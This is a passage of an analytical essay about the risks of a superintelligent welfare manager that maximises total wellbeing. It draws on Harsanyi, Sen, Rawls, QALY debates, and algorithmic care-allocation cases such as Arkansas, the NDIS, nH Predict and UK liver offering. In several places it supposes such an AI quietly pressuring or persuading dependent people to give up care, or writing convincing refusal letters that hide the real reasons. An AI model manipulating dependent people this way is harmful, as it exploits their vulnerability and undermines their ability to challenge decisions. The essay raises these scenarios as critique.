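A supporter of the manager may think such rules unnecessary if its aim is right. Suppose it tries to maximise aggregate wellbeing, the sum of everyone's welfare. That sum includes the welfare of the man who can't get out of bed without a carer, and each unit of his counts as much as anyone else's. If the manager threatened to withhold his care until he took his pills, his fear and humiliation would lower the total. Most people become dependent if they live long enough, so anyone who heard about the threat would worry about their own old age, which would lower the total further.

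The supporter is right that the man's suffering counts. But it counts only as a subtraction from the total, and a manager that maximises the total will accept any suffering that brings other people a larger gain. The safety of dependent people would then depend on how much good the money and time spent on them could do elsewhere. A manager that applied pressure quietly would also avoid frightening anyone else.

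### Harsanyi's case for adding

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best argument for adding welfare up in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, published in 1955. His theorem, which Mongin (1994) calls one of the most fascinating results of early social choice theory, rests on three assumptions about choices under risk:

- Each person ranks risky prospects consistently, in the way that expected utility theory requires. Such a person chooses as if every outcome had a number, called its utility, and the best prospect were the one with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.
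- A planner who chooses for everyone ranks prospects consistently in the same way.
- If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner.

It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. A coin toss helps to explain why. Under the first scheme, heads gives Ann 10 units of welfare and Bo nothing, and tails does the reverse. Under the second, heads gives 10 to both and tails gives nothing to either. Ann and Bo each have an even chance of 10 under both schemes. If they care only about their own welfare, both are indifferent, so the planner must be indifferent too. A planner who disliked inequality would prefer the second scheme, because Ann and Bo always end up equal under it, but the assumptions rule that preference out.

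The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to the aims of a friendly superintelligence. It argues against including a special term for equality, on the grounds that the intuition behind such a term is less trustworthy than the assumptions it conflicts with. That isn't obvious, because someone who clearly prefers the scheme that keeps Ann and Bo equal has a reason to doubt that the planner must be indifferent whenever Ann and Bo both are.

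The theorem also doesn't make the weights equal, and with only these three assumptions a person's weight could even be zero or negative. To make every weight positive, the planner must also favour any change that somebody prefers and nobody opposes. To make the weights equal, the planner must be impartial and have some way of comparing one person's utility with another's.

Harsanyi's utilities also may not measure how well anyone's life goes, because they describe how people choose between risks. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case. The economist Amartya Sen thought for similar reasons that the theorem had little to do with utilitarianism. Mongin argues that at least one of Sen's main objections can be answered, and he and Fleurbaey later developed an answer. They start with a planner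 who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up welfare, and extend that ranking to risky prospects in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then yields a weighted version of the same sum. This connects the theorem to welfare, but it will not persuade anyone who rejects adding up welfare in the riskless case.

### A hundred units and two people

Sen made the best-known objection to maximising total welfare in *On Economic Inequality* (1973), using a disabled person who gets less welfare than others from the same income. To put numbers on it, suppose A and B share 100 units of resources, such as money and carers' time. A's welfare is the square root of the number of units A receives, so each extra unit helps a little less than the one before. B is disabled and gets half as much welfare as A would from the same resources. Here is how five rules would divide the 100 units:

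| Rule | Units to A | Units to B | A's welfare | B's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 2.24 | 11.18 |
| Largest total, with at least 3 for each person | 64 | 36 | 8.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |
| Largest sum of the square roots of welfare | 61 | 39 | 7.83 | 3.11 | 10.94 |
| Equal resources | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 3.54 | 10.61 |
| Equal welfare | 20 | 80 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 |

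If each has 50 units, one more unit would raise A's welfare by about 0.07 and B's by about 0.035. A manager that maximizes total welfare therefore moves resources from B to A. It stops when A has 80 and B has 20, because one more unit would then raise either person's welfare by the same amount. B, who was already worse off, now has a quarter as many resources as A.

The manager needn't be prejudiced against B to do this. In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen mentions an interpretation on which distributing resources so that the last unit does equal good for each person treats everyone's interests equally. Under this rule, a unit of welfare counts the same whoever has it. But B's disability means it takes more resources to produce a unit of welfare in B's life, so a manager following the rule produces most of the welfare in A's.

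With the same numbers, counting B's welfare doesn't protect B from coercion. Suppose B is entitled to 50 units and the manager wants B to settle for 20. B would lose 1.30 of welfare and A would gain 1.87, so total welfare would rise by 0.57. The manager would then have a reason to pressure B as long as the pressure itself did less than 0.57 of harm. A clumsy official might cause more distress than that, but a superintelligence could probably persuade B gently, so its skill would reduce the harm that counts against coercion.

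Defenders of adding can fairly object that the example is unfair because it assumes that B does badly with every kind of resource. Disabled people often lack something cheap that would help them a lot, such as a ramp or a device that lets them speak. Suppose a powered wheelchair would let B get as much welfare from resources as A does. If it costs 5 units, the manager can buy it and divide the other 95 equally. Each then has a welfare of 6.89, and the total is 13.78 instead of 11.18. A manager that cared only about the total would buy the chair at any price up to 37.5 units.

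This is a good reply, and in many societies a competent welfare maximiser would probably spend more on disabled people than governments do now. But the reply is strongest where a disability is easiest to make up for. For someone with advanced dementia who needs two carers day and night, there may be no aid that does what a wheelchair does for someone who can't walk. People in that position are also among the least able to resist pressure. A bigger budget would give A and B more in the same proportions, unless A reached the point of wanting nothing more.

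### What the other rules value, and what they cost

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A woman who has a painful filling to avoid toothache gets the benefit herself, but if the manager takes 30 units from B so that A can gain more, nobody compensates B. A manager that considers only the total treats A and B as though they were parts of one life, in which a gain on Tuesday can make up for a loss on Monday.

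Utilitarians reply, correctly, that they know A and B are different people, and that any rule for sharing scarce resources leaves somebody worse off than another rule would. Equalizing welfare leaves A with 60 fewer units than maximizing the total would, and A isn't compensated either. So their being separate people doesn't by itself determine how the manager should divide the units. But because they are separate, the manager owes B a justification that B has some reason to accept, and A's larger gain may not be one.

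Harsanyi thought he had such a justification. He asked what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Someone with an even chance of being A or B would have an expected welfare of 5.59 if total welfare were maximized and 4.47 if welfare were equalized. Rawls argued that people choosing the basic rules of their society, without knowing their place in it or the odds, would worry mainly about the worst position. Harsanyi and Rawls disagree partly about how cautious such people should be. B may also object that the gamble is hypothetical, since B never had a chance of being A.

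Under equal welfare, nobody does worse than anyone else because of a disability. A's loss is large even in this example, where A gives up half of A's welfare to double B's, and it grows quickly as disabilities become more severe. If B got a tenth as much welfare as A from the same resources, equality would give B 99 of the 100 units and leave both with a welfare of just under 1, which few people would want, perhaps not even B.

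Sen noticed that equalising welfare can also fail disabled people. A cheerful man who can't walk may already have as much welfare as his neighbours, so he gets no wheelchair. Rawls's account can fail them too, because it judges how well off people are largely by resources such as income and leaves severe disabilities for later. If only resources count, A and B are equally well off with 50 units each. Sen proposed looking instead at what people can do, such as move about and take part in community life. On that view, the man should get a wheelchair even if he is already cheerful.

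A priority view holds that a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it. One way to apply this is to maximise the sum of the square roots of welfare, which raises B's share from 20 units to 39 and lowers total welfare by only 0.24. But someone has to choose how much extra weight to give the worse off, and there is no obvious way to do it. According to Gilardone, in *Rawls’ influence and counter-influence on Sen*, Rawls's ideas helped Sen to formulate his "weak equity axiom", which requires a person who gets less welfare from every level of income to receive more income. The square root rule gives fairly mild priority to the worse off and violates this axiom, since B still gets fewer units than A. Maximising the product of A's and B's welfare would give them 50 units each, so satisfying the axiom would require a still stronger priority.

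Priority can also lead to paternalism when a choice affects only one person. Suppose a patient's welfare will certainly be 4.9 without an operation, while the operation gives her an even chance of 9 or 1. The operation raises her average prospect from 4.9 to 5, and she wants it. A manager that adds square roots of welfare gets 2.21 without the operation and an average of 2 with it, so it would refuse. If she were as cautious about her own welfare as the manager is, she would refuse too. Her utilities in Harsanyi's sense would then be those same square roots, and if everyone were equally cautious, adding up their utilities would give A and B the 61 and 39 units that the priority view recommends. So Harsanyi's theorem can't determine whether the manager should follow the largest total or the priority view until someone decides what the utilities measure.

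A guaranteed minimum limits what the manager may take from anyone. If nobody's welfare may fall below 3, B gets 36 units and the total drops by only 0.18. A minimum of 4 would lower it by 1.18. Because the manager can still maximise the total once everyone reaches the minimum, a low minimum protects people and reduces the total fairly little.

But the line is hard to place, and a manager might use a lot of resources to lift one person just over it while ignoring larger gains for people slightly above it. For some people, no budget would be enough. If B got only a tenth as much welfare as A from the same resources, B would need 900 units to reach 3. A more practical guarantee would cover particular things, such as a carer every morning and a home the person has the right to stay in. It can't ensure a happy life, but it is easier to check, and the person can insist on it without first proving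 that the help is good value.

### What a year of life counts for

Health economists already add up something close to welfare, usually in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They weight each year of life by the person's health, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, so a year in full health is one QALY. A treatment that raises a patient's health from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years produces 3 QALYs. If it costs £30,000, that is £10,000 per QALY. An official can use this figure to compare hip replacements with cancer drugs, which is otherwise difficult.

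The weights often come from members of the public. Researchers describe a condition and ask how many years of life people would give up to avoid it. Someone who considers eight years in full health as good as ten with the condition gives it a weight of 0.8. *New EQ-5D-5L value set for the UK* (Walker, 2026) reports that researchers published new British weights in March 2026 to reflect the current population's preferences about health.

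An example in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* helps separate two ways this arithmetic can count against disabled people, through lower quality weights and through shorter lives. A health service can treat ten patients. Treated patients without a disability will live another 20 years in full health, and those with one will live another 15 years at a quality weight of 0.8. Treating nine people without a disability and one with a disability produces 192 QALYs, while treating five of each produces 160. If the service counted years without weighting them for quality, the totals would be 195 and 175. The gap would shrink from 32 to 20, and the remainder would come from the disabled patients' shorter lives.

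Some people find it more acceptable to prioritise patients by how many years they would gain than by the quality of those years, because extending life is much of the purpose of treatment. *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* describes an objection that applies to both. If a woman's disability is unrelated to her pneumonia and doesn't affect how well the antibiotics work, it seems odd to consider it when deciding whether she should have them. A manager that maximised total welfare would have to consider it, because her disability affects how much welfare the antibiotics will produce.

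Oregon ran into this problem in the early 1990s, when it wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to more of its poor residents. To pay for this, officials ranked 709 treatments and proposed to cover only the first 587. They based the ranking partly on a telephone survey that asked Oregonians how much various symptoms and limitations would reduce their quality of life. In August 1992 the federal government refused permission because it thought the ranking partly reflected a belief that disabled lives are worth less, in violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon revised the plan and received approval the following year. NCIL, a campaign group for independent living, still cites the refusal as a reason to oppose QALYs. However, officials had used something close to cost per QALY only for a first draft in 1990, which they abandoned because its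 rankings were implausible, and they built the list of 709 differently.

The National Council on Disability's *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019) revived the argument in Washington. The council, an independent federal agency, objected that QALYs place a lower value on extending disabled people's lives. It found enough evidence of discriminatory effects to justify concern, and recommended that policymakers stop relying on the measure. ICER, an American institute that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, replied the same day. It agreed nobody should use QALYs to discriminate, but thought dropping them would mean ignoring what patients say about how treatments affect their lives.

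Both sides have a point, because whether QALYs favour disabled patients depends on what the treatment does. Suppose a year of life with blindness counts as 0.6 QALYs. A drug that restores a blind man's sight for ten years gives him 4 QALYs that no sighted person could gain from it, so the measure favours him. A drug that keeps him alive for ten more years without restoring his sight gives him 6 QALYs, compared with 10 for a sighted man in otherwise perfect health. *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?* compared disabled and nondisabled patients in five such scenarios and then searched a large registry of published analyses. ISPOR's *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) summarises the result as no evidence that QALYs "inherently" disadvantage disabled people. That may be right about the measure in general,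 but QALYs still assign less value to extending the blind man's life than the sighted man's.

Health economists have proposed measures that treat such patients equally. In an example from *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, a treatment raises patients' chance of surviving a second period from 10% to 100%. Quality of life in that period is 0.8 for people with no earlier disability and 0.4 for people with one, so the same gain in survival is worth 0.72 QALYs for the first group and 0.36 for the second. Under a measure that gives every added year of life the same value, both groups score 0.90. But a measure that counts only added years would also give the same score to two drugs that each add four years of life, even if one of them leaves patients in constant pain.

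A narrower American rule took effect in July 2024. *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), a regulation from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), stops organisations that receive the department's money from denying people treatment, or giving them an unequal chance of it, by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. HHS gives the example of an insurer that values extra years of life for people with cystic fibrosis less than extra years for everyone else when it decides which drugs to cover. The rule doesn't ban QALYs or any other method outright, and organisations may still measure whether a treatment improves quality of life.

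That part of the regulation is still in force, but another part is not. Texas and four other states sued to overturn all of it, and in 2026 the federal government changed sides and settled with them. On 23 September a judge struck out the provisions requiring services in the "most integrated setting" appropriate to a disabled person, which generally means at home or in the community instead of an institution. The list of deletions in the *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) doesn't include the provision on valuing life. Hess (2026), in *AAPD Statement on Ruling Vacating Community Integration Provisions*, stresses that the underlying statutes and a Supreme Court decision against unjustified institutionalisation also remain. But a disability rights campaigner told NPR (*Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities*, 2026) that he doubted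 anyone would enforce those rights.

The case shows how insecure a guaranteed minimum can be. The department wrote a protection, then decided the law didn't support it and stopped defending it in court. A manager that wrote its own guarantees or its own rules on home care could withdraw them just as easily.

### Whose rating of a disabled life

The weights matter less if they are accurate, but disabled people often rate their own lives higher than outsiders expect. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with serious and lasting disabilities, 54% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the "disability paradox", because to most observers these people seemed to lead undesirable lives. However, they didn't ask a matched group of outsiders the same questions.

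In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues tested the comparison more directly. They gave pocket computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people, who recorded their moods several times a day for a week. The patients were about as happy as the healthy people, who greatly overestimated how miserable dialysis would make them. Healthy people probably imagine the shock of becoming ill and forget how much of an ordinary day has nothing to do with illness.

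But adaptation has limits. Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in Germany and Britain for years before and after they became disabled, and found that on average their satisfaction with life fell and didn't fully recover. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, a study of disabled Australians, found a group who kept a high quality of life over time, but this group also had less disability of every type. It concludes that there is no paradox and that some disabled people simply fare better than others. However, its measure of quality of life includes physical functioning, so people with severe physical disabilities would score lower even if they were happy.

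The evidence is strong enough that public guesses are a poor basis for deciding who lives. *Disability and Health State Utility Values* points out that most QALYs nevertheless use weights from the general population, and compares this to interviewing a majority about what a minority experiences. Some ethicists defend the practice because taxpayers fund the health service and anyone might need it one day, so perhaps their preferences should decide how it spends its money. That argument seems reasonable for choosing between a new scanner and more nurses, but it is a weak reason to rely on a factual mistake about what it is like to use a wheelchair.

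Switching to disabled people's own ratings would not help them in every case. Suppose the public gives life with a spinal injury a weight of 0.6 and people who have the injury give it 0.9. Using their rating would raise the value of ten more years of life with the injury from 6 QALYs to 9. But the value of a treatment that reversed the injury for ten years would fall from 4 QALYs to 1, and a manager might stop paying for it. People who have adapted well would be more likely to get treatment that keeps them alive but less likely to get help with walking. The manager could use their ratings for extending life and the public's for improving it, but it would then be giving the same life two different quality ratings.

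A superintelligence might not need surveys, because it could follow how each person's life felt from day to day. It would then avoid the mistake that healthy people make about dialysis. But a man could be as happy as his neighbours and still need more care than they did to stay that way, such as six hours a day. If those hours would do more good for other people, a manager that maximised total wellbeing would have a reason to take them away from him.

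## What happened when formulas allotted care and treatment

Governments, insurers and hospitals already use formulas to decide how much care a person gets. Some of these formulas are simple and very unlike a superintelligence, but their use provides the closest evidence of how dependent people fare when a calculation decides what help they get.

### Hours of care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to help elderly and disabled people on Medicaid live at home instead of in a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and judged how many hours of help they needed. That January, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the state merged two older programmes into ARChoices and began setting hours with a method called Resource Utilization Groups. Federal officials had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use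 an objective tool.

Under the new method, somebody still interviewed each person, but a program calculated their hours of care from the answers. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the program used about 60 facts, such as weight loss or use of a ventilator, to sort people into categories, each with its own number of hours. A slightly different score on a few questions could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month.

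About half of those eligible lost hours, their lawyer Kevin De Liban said in KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in-home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*. Others gained, but Legal Aid of Arkansas complained in *ARChoices* that the state had released no data on who had done well or badly. Legal Aid's *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017) reported that seven people who sued in 2017 had been getting between 40 and 56 hours a week and lost 43% on average, although their health hadn't improved. A cut of that size would take 24 hours from someone on 56. Legal Aid said that its clients went without meals and sat in their own waste. People who go to a lawyer are likely to be among the worst affected, so 43% probably overstates the typical cut.

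The official who ran the programme and senior members of his staff testified that they didn't understand the 16-page algorithm. Lecher reported that the version Arkansas used also handled cerebral palsy wrongly. The mistake affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours of care, and came to light during the litigation.

Legal Aid of Arkansas announced the first suit, on behalf of a 34-year-old man and a 90-year-old woman, in *Legal Aid Files Lawsuit Against DHS* (2016). The state lost in federal court because it hadn't properly notified people about the cuts. In May 2018 a state judge barred the department from using the formula until it had announced rules for it. The Associated Press (2018) reported that there were about 8,000 recipients and that the judge ruled against the state because public notice was inadequate. Both rulings were about procedure, so the state could still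 bring in another formula if it told people first.

Arkansas adopted a new assessment. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* describes a 71-year-old woman with leukaemia whose help fell from 33 hours a week to 24. She sued the state, alleging that it had cut care while people were still appealing. In 2023 the state paid $460,000, including lawyers' fees, to settle a case brought by three recipients, and agreed to improve the programme for all of the roughly 11,000 people then enrolled, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023). A similar dispute has since reached the courts in Nebraska, where National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services* alleges that an algorithm cut home care for many people with intellectual and developmental disabilities.

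### Support budgets in Australia

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) gives disabled people a budget to spend on support. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) calls it one of the country's most important social programmes but warns that it is growing much too fast. In October 2024 Parliament allowed a new way of setting budgets, which was planned to be phased in from mid-2026.

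A trained assessor will talk to each participant about their life and the support they need. In late 2025, Guardian Australia reported, citing an internal briefing, that a computer program would then generate the participant's plan and funding, and that staff would not be able to change either. According to a CathNews summary, officials confirmed to a Senate committee that in most cases participants would no longer be able to appeal their total funding to any outside body. The summary also said that the agency expected to save money.

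The agency has reasonable arguments for the change. The NDIS promises more consistent budgets and less need for expensive reports, which would help families who can't afford a private specialist to document what their child needs. The agency also says that the assessment "is not automated and does not use artificial intelligence", as quoted in Latest Pro News Zone's *The NDIS is introducing computer-generated plans. Here's what that means* (2025). This is compatible with the Guardian's report, because a person can conduct the interview and still have no say in how much funding follows. abilityNEWS reports that at least one psychologist considers the assessment tool too unreliable for decisions this important, while the agency replies that it will test the tool further and won't rely on one instrument alone.

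The 2026 bill that the memorandum explains would allow automated decisions in the scheme, with protections governing how they are made. Opponents point to cases from elsewhere in the Australian government. In its submission on the bill, the Human Technology Institute describes a tool introduced in July 2024 to assess older people for aged care. Human assessors have to accept the tool's results. The institute also cites Robodebt, which used averaged income figures to demand repayments that many welfare recipients didn't owe.

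Nobody knows yet how many NDIS participants would gain or lose under the new method, or by how much. Losing outside appeals is already a drawback, though, because it removes the most obvious way to find out. If a program gives a woman 20 hours of support when she needs 35, her case will look the same in the agency's figures as if she had needed 20.

### Rehabilitation and nH Predict

In the United States, most older people now get their public health insurance, Medicare, through private companies. The largest, UnitedHealth, owns naviHealth, which manages care for patients leaving hospital and uses a tool called nH Predict. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* summarises the complaint in a lawsuit filed in November 2023. According to the complaint, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with those of six million past patients to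 predict how long the patient will need care and when they should be discharged.

The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about two and a half weeks, although his physiotherapist noted that his muscles were still weak. It says he stayed in the nursing facility until he died about a year later, at a cost of roughly $150,000. It also alleges that UnitedHealth told staff to follow the tool's predictions and disciplined those who didn't. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days.

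UnitedHealth denies nearly all of this. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that nH Predict only helps people plan care, that its care coordinators may approve coverage but not refuse it, and that a doctor, one of about 122, reviews each case that might end in a refusal. This review would be a real safeguard if the doctors had the time and freedom to disagree with the prediction, and much of the case is about whether they did.

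A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to disclose what it designed the tool to do, whether that included replacing doctors' judgement, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. The company doesn't have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code, which the court thought irrelevant to a claim about contracts. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, repeats the company's denials and points out that no court has certified the case as a class action. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave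 the plaintiffs until 31 December to request certification and said it expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. That timetable may slip, since the court, in its *Scheduling Order* (2026), has already extended one deadline and asked for proposals on the others.

Public investigations give a better idea of the scale of refusals, though they don't show that nH Predict caused them. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. The staff called the figures troubling whether technology or human discretion was responsible.

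*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The contractor naviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. Across all 19 insurers in the review, patients appealed 18% of refusals and won 95% of those appeals.

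So out of every 1,000 refusals, patients appealed about 180 and won about 171. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases on average than the 820 who didn't. But if even a third of those 820 would have won, more than 270 people went without care they were entitled to, well over the 171 who won on appeal. The complaint's widely repeated figure, that only 0.2% of patients appeal, is far below the reviewers' 18%, but the two may cover different kinds of refusal. The 18% is the better guide to admissions.

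### Livers and the next five years

The United Kingdom's non-profit system for offering donated livers shows how much good a formula can do. Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient largely by estimated need. The National Liver Offering Scheme now offers most livers from adult donors who died in hospital to named patients anywhere in the country. The British Liver Trust says the scheme ranks patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. Age Discrimination Info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* reports that the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

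The score estimates how many more days a patient would live over the next five years with the liver on offer than without it. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and that survival after a transplant didn't get worse. People who joined the list lived longer overall. Death rates on the list also became more equal between age groups, because livers that would have gone to younger patients now went to older ones who had been more likely to die waiting.

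For a younger patient, however, the score can be very hard to reach. Researchers calculated scores for 1,808 people assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, using some synthetic data as well as their records. Standard measures found the older and younger patients about equally ill, but the scheme's predictions for the typical patient differed greatly:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
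|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with one, within five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Many of the younger patients would have had to become far sicker than the older ones before they were likely to get an offer. This is partly because the score counts only the first five years. Suppose a transplant would let a woman of 35 live another 30 years and a man of 65 another 12, and that without it she would live 2.4 years and he would live 0.7. Over their whole lives she gains 27.6 years and he gains 11.3, but within five years she gains 2.6 and he gains 4.3, so he gets the liver.

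That may still be the right decision. He will probably die if the scheme passes him over, and she may live long enough to receive another liver. Survival is harder to predict over 30 years than over five. But she may keep losing to people like him until she is too ill for surgery, and this wouldn't show in the scheme's good overall figures. The Edinburgh researchers also doubted the predictions, because follow-up was short and waiting-list data can be biased. Younger patients already waited longer before 2018, so the scheme didn't cause all of their disadvantage.

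Patients and doctors can find out much about how the scheme works. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) describes how an attempt to update the score produced unexpected results, which led its advisers to change the baseline year. The service introduced new estimates in October 2022, according to its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. A national panel considers appeals from patients who fall outside the usual criteria for joining the list, but this doesn't help someone already on the list with a low score. The scheme remains in use under the service's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

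### Tests of language models

The systems used in Arkansas and to allocate livers follow rules that people wrote or fitted to records. Language models learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, and care staff have started using them to summarise notes. Sam Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the records of 617 older people from a London council, made a male and a female version of each, and had several models summarise both. Summaries by Google's Gemma included more about men's physical and mental health problems and tended to play down women's needs. If a council allocated care using these summaries, women might get less. Meta's Llama 3 summarised both versions alike, so the bias is avoidable.

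In *AccessEval*, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models pairs of questions in which only one question mentioned a disability. The questions covered six areas of life and nine kinds of disability. When a question mentioned a disability, the answers tended to be more negative in tone, rely more on stereotypes and contain more factual errors. The differences were largest for hearing, speech and mobility impairments.

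In the largest of these tests, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same medical details but different descriptions of the patient. Some patients described as gay or transgender got recommendations for a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. Patients described as rich got more scans. The descriptions included race, income and housing, so the study shows that an irrelevant label can change a model's advice, but it doesn't show what effect the label "disabled" would have.

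None of these three studies had a model divide a budget between disabled people and others, which would test a future manager more directly. Newer models may also do better. The method of changing one detail and seeing whether the answer changes would work on any system that couldn't tell it was being tested, but a superintelligence probably could tell.

### What greater capability would cure

A superintelligence would avoid many of the mistakes in these cases. It wouldn't mishandle cerebral palsy for hundreds of people, and it would read the physiotherapist's notes. It wouldn't need to sort people into a few categories, because it could talk to each of them for as long as necessary. It could also predict survival after a liver transplant much more accurately, which would remove one good reason for looking only five years ahead.

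But better predictions don't change what a system is for. The Senate report describes how CVS, another large insurer, tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many cases that the company wanted to refuse. A more accurate model would have had the same problem. UnitedHealthcare staff also met in December 2022 to explore whether machine learning could predict which refusals patients would appeal. The report doesn't show that the company used such predictions to decide whom to refuse. But an insurer with perfect predictions could approve the 180 people in every 1,000 who would have appealed and refuse the other 820. There would be no appeals and no reversals, so a regulator who judged insurers by their reversal rate would rate it highly.

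A well-meaning welfare manager with a limited budget would still have to refuse some people, and if it maximised total wellbeing, it could have a reason to refuse those who cost most to help. Its defenders can blame these failures on greedy companies and stingy governments, but assuming that the manager means well removes the profit motive, not the limited budget. The liver scheme's designers also meant well, yet their choice of five years mattered a great deal to a woman of 35, and a more capable system wouldn't automatically correct that choice.

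Greater capability would solve part of the problem of giving reasons. The Arkansas officials couldn't explain their formula, but a superintelligence could explain its decision to each person in words they understood. However, an explanation can satisfy someone without giving the real reason for the decision. Humana, a third insurer in the Senate report, changed the templates for its refusal letters, and one of its senior doctors thought the changes would help it to "uphold a denial on appeal". A superintelligence could write much more convincing letters, which would make right refusals easier to accept but also make wrong ones harder to challenge.

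Greater capability would do least to help people challenge decisions. Australian officials restricted outside appeals by changing the rules, and a more capable program wouldn't restore those appeals. The people in these cases were mostly old, ill or disabled, and many depended on free lawyers. If the Minnesota case is ready for trial on schedule, more than five years will have passed since Gene Lokken broke his leg. A superintelligent manager could decide his claim in a second, but if it decided wrongly, he would still need someone with the time to hear his appeal and the power to overrule the decision.

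### Whether people would have done better

These formulas should be compared with actual human judgement, which is imperfect. In Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues' 2021 survey of 714 American doctors, 82% said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people, and only 41% were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care. The Arkansas nurses may have been inconsistent or had favourites, and nobody could inspect their judgement line by line, the way the lawyers eventually inspected the formula.

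Of these four cases, the liver scheme offers the best direct comparison, since it replaced a system that relied more on local decisions, and fewer people died waiting. But the scheme changed where livers were offered as well as how patients were ranked, so the score may not explain all of the improvement. Outside health care, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared New York judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. They estimated that using the algorithm could have cut the number of defendants jailed by up to 42% without any increase in crime, and could have reduced racial disparities too. Although this was a simulation, it is good evidence that formulas can be fairer than officials.

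A program that gives too little weight to cerebral palsy harms everyone in the state with the condition at once, whereas a nurse who makes the same mistake harms only the people she visits, some of whom may get a different nurse next year. Arkansas could have learned which did better by having nurses and the program each assess the same few hundred people, then checking six months later who had fallen, missed meals or gone into a nursing home.

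## Whether abundance removes the reasons for coercion

A limited budget forces even a well-meaning manager to refuse some people, but a supporter can answer that a superintelligence would create so much wealth that the budget wouldn't run out. The argument goes like this:

1. People put pressure on dependent people because their care costs somebody else money, time or sleep.
2. A superintelligence would make care nearly free.
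3. So the reason for the pressure would disappear.

Under abundance, a man who can't get out of bed without a carer can have a cure on the day he asks, if one exists. If there isn't one, machines lift, wash and feed him at any hour without getting tired or resentful, and his wife sleeps through the night. Neither of them needs a job, so his illness doesn't threaten their home, and nobody has anything to gain by making him feel like a burden.

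Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of it would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year and provide futuristic healthcare. To reach that size, the world economy would have to grow 50 to 75 times, or roughly six doublings. At the past century's pace of one doubling of output per person every 35 years, that would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that machines as capable as people could make the economy double every year, or even every month.

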